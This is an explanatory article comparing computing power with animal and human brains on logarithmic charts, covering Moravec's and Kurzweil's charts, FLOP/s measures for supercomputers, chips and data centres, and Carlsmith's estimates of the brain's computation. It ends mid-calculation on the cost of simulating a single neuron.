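# Comparing AI computing power with animal and human brains on logarithmic charts

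## What a chart of brains and computers shows

A chart of brains and computers plots both on one scale of computing speed. Computers appear as points that usually rise over the years. Animal and human brains appear as other points or as horizontal lines, each placed at a brain estimate, which is the speed the chart's author thinks a computer would need to do what that brain does. A crossing date is the year when the computers' trend line, if extended, reaches a brain estimate. Since the 1970s, forecasters have used crossing dates to guess when computers might match a mouse or a human. The two best-known charts come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who led early work on machines that read text and recognize speech.

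Moravec came to the subject out of frustration at Stanford in the 1970s, where he was writing programs to steer a vehicle by television camera and his computer needed minutes to process each frame. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than such computers, and thought that engineers could close the gap in a decade. He drew an early chart for a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), and developed the comparison in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). Kurzweil extended the machine curve through the twenty-first century in a 2001 essay and in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a long study of the brain's computing power alone, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does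 It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures to estimate how much computation it would take to produce a human-level system.

The charts use brains for comparison because the brain is the only system known to have general intelligence. The amount of computation it does must therefore be enough for general intelligence, given the right software. Computing power, unlike insight, can also be plotted over time. Moravec found that the price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. He compared AI to flight, where birds and bats had proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but designing an aeroplane around a weak engine was painfully difficult. With enough power, he thought, crude designs would work and the refinements would follow.

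In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of the time could reach it if programmed well enough. Matching the brain estimate may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary for human-level intelligence, though McCarthy granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), Kurzweil agrees that the hardware is not sufficient and says the software is still to come, but he considers the hardware necessary.

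### Units for machines and for brains

The older charts measure computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) gives the addition of two ten-digit numbers as an example of one instruction. Newer estimates count floating-point operations (FLOPs). A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent, so the same format can hold both very large and very small quantities. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one FLOP.

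FLOP/s measures how fast a machine computes, while FLOP measures the total computation it performs. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike, and in this example that would produce an error of a factor of about 30 million.

Both units are necessary because a modern AI system uses computation in two stages. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers over a huge body of examples before release, and the total computation this takes is its training compute. Running the finished system takes computation at a certain rate for as long as it works. A brain estimate is also a rate, so it should be compared with the rate for running an AI system. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected large computers at the factory, perhaps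 a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to do the learning once. Modest processors would then run copies of the result, whereas each animal has to learn for itself.

A neuron is a nerve cell. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, though older charts round this to 100 billion. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its fibre, and a synapse is the junction where that pulse affects the next cell. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Moravec instead scaled up from the retina and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith compared four methods and, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, judged it more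 likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 110 to 120. Distances on a logarithmic axis represent ratios instead, which makes the step from 10 to 20 as long as the step from 100 to 200. The marks for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore evenly spaced, each one order of magnitude above the last. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the bottom edge of the chart is a positive number chosen by its author.

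Kurzweil gives the example of the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. A logarithmic axis shows these changes as the same size because both are a factor of four, while on an ordinary axis the first is invisible beside the second.

For a worked case, take GPT-2 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2023. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for training the first and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the second. The ratio is

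2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.3 × 10²¹ ≈ 9,100.

A point's height on the axis is the base-10 logarithm of its value, which is 21.36 for GPT-2 and 25.32 for GPT-4. The difference is 3.96, so GPT-4 is just under four orders of magnitude above GPT-2. On a linear axis one metre tall, with zero at the bottom and GPT-4 at the top, GPT-2 would be about a tenth of a millimetre above zero.

Logarithmic charts are easy to misread in two ways. First, the point halfway between the models on the logarithmic axis is not their ordinary average. It is about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly fifty times less. Second, large errors look small. If a chart covers thirty orders of magnitude in thirty centimetres, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by three millimetres, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten is off by one centimetre.

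When the horizontal axis is time, the shape of the line carries information too. Suppose a quantity starts at x₀ and grows by a constant factor g every year. After t years,

log₁₀ x = log₁₀ x₀ + t × log₁₀ g,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log₁₀ g. Steady percentage growth of any size is therefore straight, and faster growth is only steeper. Doubling every three years climbs 0.1 of an order of magnitude a year; doubling every year climbs 0.3. If the doubling time itself gets shorter, the slope increases as one moves right and the line bends upward. An upward bend on a logarithmic chart thus means growth faster than exponential, a stronger claim than the familiar upward sweep of an ordinary graph.

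### Moravec's chart of speed and memory

Moravec's 1978 chart, typed in keyboard characters, already had the layout he kept in later versions. Computing power runs up the side and storage along the bottom, both on logarithmic scales. A sponge and a slug are near the lower left. A bee is among the fastest scientific computers of the day, above the PDP-10 that AI laboratories used. Humans are far above every machine. The sperm whale, which has the largest brain of any animal, is above humans, which is a reason not to read height on such a chart as a ranking by intelligence.

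The classic chart appeared in *Robot* in 1998. Moravec's *MIPS and megabytes* (1998) describes its layout, with processing power in MIPS on the vertical axis and memory in megabytes on the horizontal. Each division is a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings. By Moravec's conversion, a housefly, with some 100,000 neurons, belongs at about 100 MIPS, level with the computer in Navlab, a self-driving van of the 1990s. The human is two divisions higher, at 100 million MIPS. On the horizontal axis, the human is at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte per synapse.

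The human brain falls on the diagonal that marks one megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed. Moravec observed that general-purpose computers had stayed near that diagonal throughout their history, because a machine with too little memory for its speed can hold only small programs, and one with too much takes painfully long to run programs that fill its memory. He explained the match with brains by noting that people build computers to respond on a human time scale.

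An asterisk in the figure marks the universal computers. Moravec placed each animal at the size of the smallest universal computer that could imitate its behaviour. A computer of 100 million MIPS could, with the right program, do what a human does, but a human could not match that computer at arithmetic. A person doing sums by hand manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, so rating people by arithmetic would place them fourteen orders of magnitude lower on the chart. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a similar but smaller gap between its special chips, which were worth 3 million MIPS at chess, and its general-purpose part, which could do about a thousand MIPS.

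This figure has no time axis, so readers can't get a date from it alone. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) describes a second chart Moravec drew, which plots the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 machines between 1900 and 1997. This measure of speed per unit of money, called price-performance, bends upward on the chart. In 2003 Moravec combined the two ideas by placing a column of "brain equivalent" animals beside the price-performance curve, at matching heights, so that readers could compare a year's computers with a guppy or a mouse.

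### Kurzweil's curve and its brain levels

Kurzweil's chart has evenly spaced years along the bottom and calculations per second per $1,000 up the side on a logarithmic scale. In the 2001 essay he plotted 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the electromechanical equipment used in the 1890 United States census, and adjusted prices for inflation. He expected the points to form a straight line, but they formed a curve. When the Foresight Institute carried a redrawn version, its designer invited readers to try fitting a straight line and see that it fails.

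The chart "Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century" in his 2005 book keeps these axes and projects the curve beyond existing machines. Horizontal lines mark the capacity of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains together. The year below the point where the curve meets a line is when computers are projected to reach that capacity.

The appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), has the formula behind the curve. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it amounts to

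S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. For 2023 it is almost exactly 16. In the book, Kurzweil put the human level at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so he gave 2023 as the year a $1,000 computer would reach it. The line bends because the year is in an exponent inside another exponent.

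### Measurement, estimate and assumption

The machine points rest on measurement, since those computers were real products with sale prices and speeds that could be timed. The agreement between Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves is weaker confirmation than it seems, though, because the sources for *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, Kurzweil's companion chart of past machines, include Moravec's data. A price curve also doesn't show how much computing power AI researchers used. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, recounts that their programs stayed at around 1 MIPS, "barely insect power", from 1960 to 1990 because laboratories moved to cheaper machines as fast as computing improved.

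The brain levels are estimates, since a brain's computing speed can't be measured directly. They look as certain as the computer figures, but they change when their author reconsiders. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) put a lizard at 5,000 MIPS and a mouse at 100,000; three years later Moravec put them at 10,000 and 300,000. His human figure rose from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in 1998, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Kurzweil's appendix gives 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain's regions do and 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, for simulating its cells in more detail. The usual defence is that an error in a brain's level only slightly changes the date when computers are predicted to reach it. *Singularity missed* (2024), on Piekniewski's blog, objects that this skips the question of whether brains belong on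 the chart at all.

The line past the last plotted machine is an assumption. Moravec predicted affordable human-equivalent hardware in the 2020s by assuming that the pace of the late 1990s would hold for three more decades. Kurzweil assumed that the line would keep bending upward. For 2000 and later, his 2001 figures also switch to counting the simple calculations of a simulated neural network, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculations. That switch alone raised his figures by as much as about six years of growth at the rate he was using.

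## Choosing a measure of machine capacity

Moravec's charts plot whole computers, while Kurzweil's plot the computing power that $1,000 would buy. The same axis could instead show the world's fastest supercomputer, a single chip or an entire data centre. Some comparisons use training compute, model size or power consumption instead of speed. Each measure suits a different question about machines and brains, so readers need to know which question an author had in mind to interpret the date at which a chart shows machines matching brains.

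### One brain estimate, several crossing years

This comparison assumes a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith judged more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and changes only the machine measure.

In 2008 Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first computer to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on Linpack. This test times the solution of a very large set of linear equations, and the TOP500 list uses it to rank the world's supercomputers. Roadrunner scored 1.026 × 10¹⁵, so a chart of the fastest machines crosses 10¹⁵ in 2008. The speed of the fastest machine is the right measure for determining when anyone could first have run a computation this fast. It is a poor guide to what AI researchers could use, since Roadrunner cost more than $100 million and Los Alamos wanted it for simulating nuclear weapons.

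On a chart of single chips, machines roughly match the brain estimate fourteen years later, in 2022. NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor released that year, has a top speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1% below the estimate. A single chip is roughly the amount of hardware that might fit in a robot or under a desk.

For $1,000 of hardware the crossing is still ahead. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that NVIDIA launched in January 2025 at $1,999, reaches 209.5 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). That makes 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000, too low by a factor of 9.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate the wait is

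ln 9.5 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 5.6 years,

which ends in 2030. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, stretches the answer from 2029 to 2032. The rate also comes from data-centre chips, so applying it to a gaming card is a guess. Starting from an H100 at an assumed $30,000 gives 2031.

| What the axis shows | Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer, 64-bit | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
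| One chip, 16-bit | H100 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 2022 |
| $1,000 of hardware, 16-bit | RTX 5090, per $1,000 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ in 2025 | about 2030 |

The rows use the same estimate for the brain, yet their dates are 22 years apart. Price-performance gives the latest date because it sets the most demanding condition, that ordinary buyers can afford this much computing.

Even "$1,000" is ambiguous, because people can buy hardware or rent it. Moravec and Kurzweil both meant the purchase price. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) uses a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for one AI processor in a data centre. At that price, $1,000 pays for 12 to 17 days on a chip that already meets the brain estimate. A chart that mixes in rental prices will therefore give a much earlier date for machines matching the brain.

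### Peak speed, achieved speed and precision

The table mixes achieved and peak speeds, a common flaw in published charts. Roadrunner's figure is an achieved speed, which is the number of useful operations divided by the time they took. The other two are peak speeds. A manufacturer calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units on the chip by the operations each can finish per clock tick, and then by the clock rate. No real program keeps every unit busy on every tick. Even on Linpack, an unusually favourable program, Roadrunner achieved about three-quarters of its peak of 1.38 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

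Training a large AI model might achieve 40% of a chip's peak speed. If so, an H100 sustains only 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the single-chip crossing moves to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in 2024, and its chips have about 2.5 times the H100's peak. NVIDIA's data sheet also lists a higher marketing figure for the H100, nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, but it applies only to networks in which half the values are zeros in a regular pattern.

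Achieved speed isn't a fixed property of a chip either. MLPerf Training is a set of timed AI training tasks that manufacturers run on their own machines. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* covers a round in which better software made the same AMD hardware about 20% faster and the same NVIDIA hardware 20% to 85% faster, depending on the task. Load matters even more when a system is answering users. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin. It produced about 48,900 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests but about 800 with five, so a single figure for its achieved speed can differ 60-fold depending on which load is chosen. Each user, however, got 32 tokens a second in the busy case and 161 in the quiet one.

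Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number has about sixteen decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. The H100's peak is 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 64 bits, 9.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. A chart can therefore correctly place the same chip at a fifteenth of the brain estimate or at twice that estimate, depending on the precision used.

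Differences in numerical precision are a serious problem for any chart that runs from old supercomputers to new AI chips. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic because supercomputers mostly run physical simulations. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* explains that rounding errors can accumulate in these simulations. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, and chip designers have taken advantage of this. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) per Vera Rubin processor in a 4-bit format, which allows only sixteen possible values for each stored number. Part of the steep rise in AI chip speeds therefore comes from counting less precise operations.

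Signals between neurons are noisy, so 64 bits is surely more precision than a synapse needs, but nobody has settled how few bits would be enough for a fair comparison with the brain. A chart can at least use one precision throughout. For AI chips of the past decade, 16 bits is a reasonable choice, though it makes older supercomputers look slower than they would on tasks that need the extra digits.

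### Memory and communication

For much of what AI systems now do, moving numbers from memory to the processor takes longer than computing with them. A language model generates text one token at a time. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) describes how, for each token, the chip has to read all the model's active parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) from memory.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on one H100. The chip's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, and it can generate 48 tokens a second for a single user. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The achieved speed is

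48 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

or about a third of 1% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users together, since one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to keep a working record of every user's earlier text, and with long conversations those records fill the memory before the arithmetic units are busy.

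Comparing NVIDIA's H100 and H200 supports this account. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, so the two chips would share a point on a chart of peak speeds. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast. Amazon's Trainium3 is a more extreme case. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures appear in *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), puts its 4-bit peak at about 17% of that of NVIDIA's GB300, a leading Blackwell chip, and its memory bandwidth at about 60%. Trainium3 costs about 30% as much to own and run, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it would earn a better profit margin than the GB300 on one model. Trainium3's advantage can disappear while it processes a user's prompt, because it handles those tokens in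 parallel and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

In November 2026 Epoch AI proposed a measure that accounts for these limits, the Inference Performance Index (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Inference means running a finished model, and the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on a fixed job. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, much like an AI agent partway through a long task. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and the number formats the chip supports.

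The index changes the ranking of chips a great deal. A GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit peak of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity on the index. The links between chips make a large difference by themselves. Nexithon Technologies notes that the same Blackwell silicon scores about 1.9 times as high per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of eight. Growth is also faster on the index. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies it to the AI chips sold worldwide and finds that their inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold by mid-2026, while their 8-bit peak had grown 2.6-fold.

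The index is still a model of what hardware could do. When Epoch AI tested it on a GB300 running Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, the real throughput was about half the prediction. The factor of 25 applies to a job with a lot of stored text, and would differ for a job with short prompts. Nobody has a brain estimate in these units, which makes brain comparisons harder. A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so the brain has no obvious counterpart to the traffic between a chip's memory and its processor. FLOP/s remains the only unit with estimates for both brains and machines. Where there is a choice, the speed a machine achieves on work like the brain's is the better measure, because a chip whose peak speed equals the brain estimate will probably fall short of it in practice.

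### Data centres and training runs in late 2026

A GB300 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or two and a half times the brain estimate in the example. Construction Physics gives the size of a typical AI data centre as about 100,000 H100 equivalents, which is a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Hardwareluxx counts 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips there. The GB200 has about the same 16-bit peak as the GB300, so the total is

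550,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s,

or 1.4 million brain estimates.

That number helps estimate how many AI workers of a given size could run at once. It doesn't mean that Colossus 2 could run one mind a million times as capable as a person's, or a person's mind a million times as fast. Splitting one task across half a million chips requires constant communication between them, and many tasks don't split well.

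Training compute belongs on a different axis because it is a total, not a rate. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article of 15 October. That is more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train GPT-1 (2018). A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Comparing a training total with a brain requires choosing how many years of brain activity to count, a choice that belongs with estimates of training requirements.

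These totals are outsiders' estimates, because the companies don't publish the details. One can check the GPT-6 Astra figure against the hardware. Infobae reports that OpenAI used 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days. For 120 days, or 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds, each processor would have had to sustain

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 1.04 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

and for 90 days about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. If the processors were GB200s working in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 39% to 51% of peak, which is believable. H100s would have had to run at or above their 16-bit peak for months. So the two reports fit together, provided the chips were recent ones, though both could also go back to the same assumptions.

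Such estimates are loose even for older models. For GPT-2, which is seven years old, Internazionale gives 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and Construction Physics gives 2.3 × 10²¹, about a twofold difference. For newer models, some evidence now comes from inside a company, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to IT之家's account of the post, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. At face value, the figures put two leading developers at least a factor of ten apart in the same year, so "the frontier training run" is a band on the chart rather than a point.

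### Parameters and synapses

Journalists and some researchers compare a model's parameters with the brain's synapses. The analogy has some basis, because most parameters in an artificial neural network set how strongly one unit affects another, and the strength of a synapse plays a similar role between neurons. By this measure, machines are well behind the brain. *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, an article in Tom's Hardware, gives the size of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as a trillion parameters, which is a hundredth of Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion synapses.

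A parameter count describes how much a model stores, but it is a bad guide to how much the model computes. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, uses all 405 billion. Kimi therefore does about a thirteenth of the computation per token, although it has two and a half times as many parameters. The brain may have a similar gap, since most synapses are inactive at any given moment, but there is no reason to expect the proportions to match.

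Charts of speed leave out memory. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, a human brain would hold 100 trillion bytes. A GB300 holds 288 billion bytes, so it would take about 350 of them to match the brain's storage, although a single GB300 already exceeds the estimate of the brain's speed.

Moravec found that computers had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. Today's AI chips have far less memory relative to their speed. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a GB300 runs at 2.5 billion MIPS with 288,000 megabytes of memory. That is one megabyte for every 8,700 MIPS, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Moravec's ratio. An undated analysis on the electronics site ALLPCB found that chip memory had been doubling about every four years and computing speed every 2.3 years, which would produce this kind of gap.

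Memory gives yet another crossing year. AMD's MI455X, from 2026, holds 432 billion bytes, according to PCQuest, and a chip would need about 230 times as much to match the brain's 100 trillion. If memory per chip doubles every four years, that will happen around 2057. Memory grew much faster than that between the H100, which had 80 billion bytes in 2022, and the MI455X, and continuing at that pace gives 2039. Neither date is very reliable, because designers can connect many chips and have had little reason to put 100 trillion bytes on one. Still, the dates show that one chip equaled one brain in 2022 only in arithmetic.

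### Comparing by watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 50 megawatts uses as much power as 2.5 million brains. This ratio compares only electricity use, though people sometimes offer it as a measure of how much thinking the data centre could do. It would be the same whether the building contained Roadrunners or GB300s, which do very different amounts of computation per watt.

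Comparing a data center with brains by operations requires knowing which chips it contains. Tom's Hardware rates the GB300 at 1,400 watts for the chip itself and 2.55 kilowatts including all the power a site draws per chip. At the higher figure, fifty megawatts supports about 19,600 chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 49,000 times the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, whereas comparing by power gives a ratio of 2.5 million.

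On these assumptions, the brain gets about 51 times as much computation from each watt as the GB300. Counting only the chip's own 1,400 watts lowers the factor to 28. Using Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, instead of 10¹⁵, lowers the original 51 to five. At 10¹³, the figure he used in the 1980s, the GB300 is about twice as efficient as the brain. Claims that the brain is vastly more efficient than any computer therefore depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power, even when they are stated only in terms of watts.

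Power is the right measure when electricity limits a project. The GB300 needs about one kilowatt to deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak, fifty times what a brain uses. This would be a severe handicap in a robot that carries its own battery. In a data centre that pays ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about ten cents an hour, while renting the same share of a chip would cost a dollar or more.

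## Estimating how much the human brain computes

Published figures for the brain's computing power differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model that tracks individual molecules. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy. Finding the date when AI crosses the human brain's level on a chart requires a narrower figure, the speed at which a computer could do the brain's mental work by any method.

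Carlsmith treats that work as a set of tasks with inputs and outputs. His examples include reading the description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. It doesn't matter whether the computer is conscious or resembles a brain inside. He also assumes it has all the memory and communication it needs, so a real machine that reaches his figure could still be unable to do the tasks.

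Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to learn from is steel. Working out how many bricks would do the job of that steel might show that 100,000 are enough, but it wouldn't give the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. There is also no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

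A brain estimate is a budget of computing power that is probably enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. It is not a measurement of the brain or the minimum that a computer would need. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this budget.

### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Carlsmith most trusts the method that follows the signals between cells. Processes inside a neuron affect behaviour only if they change the signals it sends, so a program that reproduces those signals can leave out much of the cell's chemistry. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage across the next cell's membrane by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If that voltage passes a threshold, the next cell fires its own spike.

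The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes each one receives per second and by the FLOP needed to handle each spike. Carlsmith's low and high values give

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Neuroscientists usually estimate that a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The range is this wide because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

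The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But each spike uses energy, and the brain has little to spare. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire 0.16 times a second on average. Even with values that understated the energy used per spike, he got only 0.94. Firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and firing 13 times a second would use more than the whole body does. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

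Handling a spike could take as little as one FLOP, because the program only has to add the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The addition doesn't need much precision. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from less than one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemicals unreliably, and the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOP for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOP is more than enough to cover this.

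A program also has to work out when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as processing the spikes that reach synapses. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds.

The total depends on the neuron model. The simple units in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many known firing patterns with two equations, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how channels in the membrane open and close during a spike, bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the last of these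 is more than the brain's tasks require, and suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view would agree.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows what learning rule the brain follows. Simple rules that adjust a synapse based on activity on both sides of it might take 3 to 5 FLOP per adjustment. Gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI systems, takes about twice as much computation as running the same network without learning. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning also fits within 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. But slow chemical changes might also need updating between spikes. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses had ten variables tracking these changes, and each variable took one operation a hundred times a second, the updates would add 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

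Most of the brain's other signals seem to take little computation to model. Neuropeptides, a class of chemical messengers, spread slowly through groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and take part in some processing, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

Direct electrical connections between neurons are a possible exception, since they pass current continuously. If a program updated them every millisecond, they would account for most of its computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out of his estimate mainly because specialists treat their role as minor, which isn't strong evidence that it is.

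The main objection to the method is that neuroscientists don't know which details matter. They can't record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and for most circuits they don't know what task the circuit performs. Better recordings might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had complete access to the workings of a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, and applied standard neuroscience methods to it. They found interesting patterns, but these didn't explain how the chip processes information.

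With so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends a lot on what they take as the default. Some start from a simple model and ask for proof that it leaves out something important, while others start from the full biology and ask for proof that a simplification is safe. Neither side can currently provide the proof the other wants.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The best evidence for a figure far above 10¹⁷ comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, first released in 2019 and published in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, predicted the spikes accurately and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

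Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor. Its effect depends on the voltage already present at its location on the cell, so inputs that arrive close together can have a joint effect quite different from the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed this mechanism from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith worked out the cost of the larger network and checked the figure with Beniaguev. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, and the other six each combine 128 channels over 35 steps. The number of multiplications, each with an addition, is

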